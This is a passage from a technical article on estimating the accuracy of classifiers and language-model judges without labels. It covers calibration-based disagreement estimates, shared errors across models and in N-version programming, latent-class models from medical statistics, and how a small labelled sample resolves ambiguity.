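Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two runs disagree equals the error rate of a single run, on average, if the set of all possible runs is calibrated. For a yes-or-no question, calibration means that when a share *p* of the runs output yes for each item in a group, the same share of those items are truly yes. Two runs chosen at random then disagree with probability *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p*. A single run is wrong with the same probability, because the true answer has the same distribution as another run's answer.

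For example, suppose 90% of the runs say yes to each item in a group. Two runs then disagree 18% of the time. If 90% of the items are truly yes, a single run is also wrong 18% of the time. But if only 60% are truly yes, a single run is wrong 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42% of the time, while the disagreement rate is still 18%. Mistakes that recur in nearly every run therefore make the estimate too optimistic.

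Checking calibration requires labels, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this would defeat the purpose of the method. They think calibration may be safe to assume, though, when the new data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular and argue that anyone with labels might as well measure the error directly. They trained 25 networks and found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased, even on familiar kinds of image, and was worse still on images from another source.

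The theory may be less useful than the observation. Kirsch and Gal also found that error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, which poor calibration does not explain. Jiang and colleagues found that the equality held approximately for many changes of image style, but not all. It failed for networks that were pretrained on a large image collection, trained further on photographs, and then used to classify cartoons or sketches. A user with unfamiliar data cannot know in advance whether the equality will hold.

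In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) note that a second model often makes mistakes similar to the first model's, so agreement between the two overestimates accuracy. To make disagreement more informative, they train a group of models, mark the items on which the group disagrees with the original model, and train new groups to disagree with the original model on those items. This works if the group is either right or divided wherever the original model is wrong, but it misses any mistake that the group confidently repeats.

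### Evidence on shared mistakes

Engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed, in N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 versions, written from one specification by programmers at two universities, failed independently. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. After analyzing the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the way teams develop software would do little to prevent these shared failures.

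Independence is especially hard to demonstrate for very reliable programs. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000, independence implies that they fail together on one in 100 million. A tester would have to run several hundred million inputs to check this, which is enough to measure the joint failure rate without assuming independence. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption for life-critical software.

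Language models also share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. Chance is a low baseline, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone, including people. But errors that coincide inflate the three-classifier formula's estimates whatever their cause. Even questions that are hard for every model are enough to violate conditional independence.

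Choosing models from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but also that more accurate models shared more errors regardless of who made them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had LLM judges choose the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

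These correlations are large enough to make the three-classifier formula badly wrong. On one of the datasets that Hossain and colleagues used, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average accuracy of 92%, and their errors correlated at 0.56 on average. Three judges with these averages would agree on about 94% of the pairs, and the formula would estimate their accuracy as 97%. On a second dataset, about safety, the average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60, so the judges would agree on about 84% of the pairs and the formula would give 91%.

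Researchers often summarise shared errors as an effective number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas Kohli's model of independent errors predicts fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

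Kohli's correct answers are the majority opinions of 100 people, and people disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the questions, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. Defensible answers are less likely to explain the result on Colombian law, where a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%. In the earlier example, a majority vote of the three classifiers would be right 90.2% of the time if their errors were independent. If the first two shared mistakes, it would be right 88% of the time, which is worse than using classifier 1 alone. Voting may still be sensible, because nobody can reliably identify the best model without labels.

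*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three language models correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The models' correlation is partly due to surprising events. When one happens, all the forecasters who sensibly gave it a low probability have a large error in the same direction, even if none of them made a mistake.

### Equal fit, different accuracies

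If errors may be dependent, the model can include the dependence. Medical statisticians have developed many latent-class models that do this, because diagnostic tests often respond to the same substance in the blood or miss the same mild cases. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004) found that the estimated error rates were sensitive to the kind of dependence assumed, but that it was generally nearly impossible to tell from the data which model was right.

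The three classifiers show how this can happen. Suppose that half the items are truly yes and that the agreement rates are 85%, 66% and 62%. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | Independent errors | Classifiers 1 and 2 share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 1, 2 and 3 | 0.98, 0.86, 0.67 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 |
| All three agree | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Only 3 differs | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Only 2 differs | 9.5% | 9.5% |
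| Only 1 differs | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Both explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of answers, so no number of additional unlabelled items would help to choose between them. The accuracies are therefore not identifiable without a further assumption.

Extra tests help to some extent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that with more than three tests, researchers can add correlations to the model and see whether it fits better. Its analysis of laboratory methods for a genetic test found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. But *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of diagnostic studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that distinguishing two common forms of dependence is typically very difficult even with ten tests, and few studies have that many.

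In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but treating one imperfect test as the truth was much worse.

### What a few labels add

Albert and Dodd later studied cases where researchers learn the true status of some of the patients. According to the National Institutes of Health, knowing the true status of even a small percentage made the estimates insensitive to the kind of dependence assumed.

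In the example, an expert could label 100 items chosen at random. Classifier 1 should make about 2 errors on them if the first explanation is right and about 10 if the second is right, so its error count would usually show which explanation is correct. Classifier 3's error count could not, because it should be about 33 under the first explanation and about 30 under the second.

The labels also make the unlabelled items useful again. If classifier 1 is right on 90% of the labelled items, *b*₁ is estimated as 0.8. If classifier 3's errors are also independent of the others', *b*₃ is *q*₁₃/*b*₁ = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, and *b*₂ is *q*₂₃/*b*₃ = 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. These values give the correct accuracies, 0.7 for classifier 3 and 0.8 for classifier 2, without using the misleading agreement between classifiers 1 and 2. With 100 labels and many unlabelled items, the standard error of classifier 3's accuracy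 is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 from the labels alone.

This saving depends on knowing which classifier is independent. Without that knowledge, cheap judgments can replace fewer labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

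The labelled items must also represent the rest. If doctors perform biopsies only on patients who test positive, for example, they will never find the cases that every test missed. The labels don't all have to be correct. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately reversed up to 10% of their labels, the estimated correlation between the judges' errors rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.
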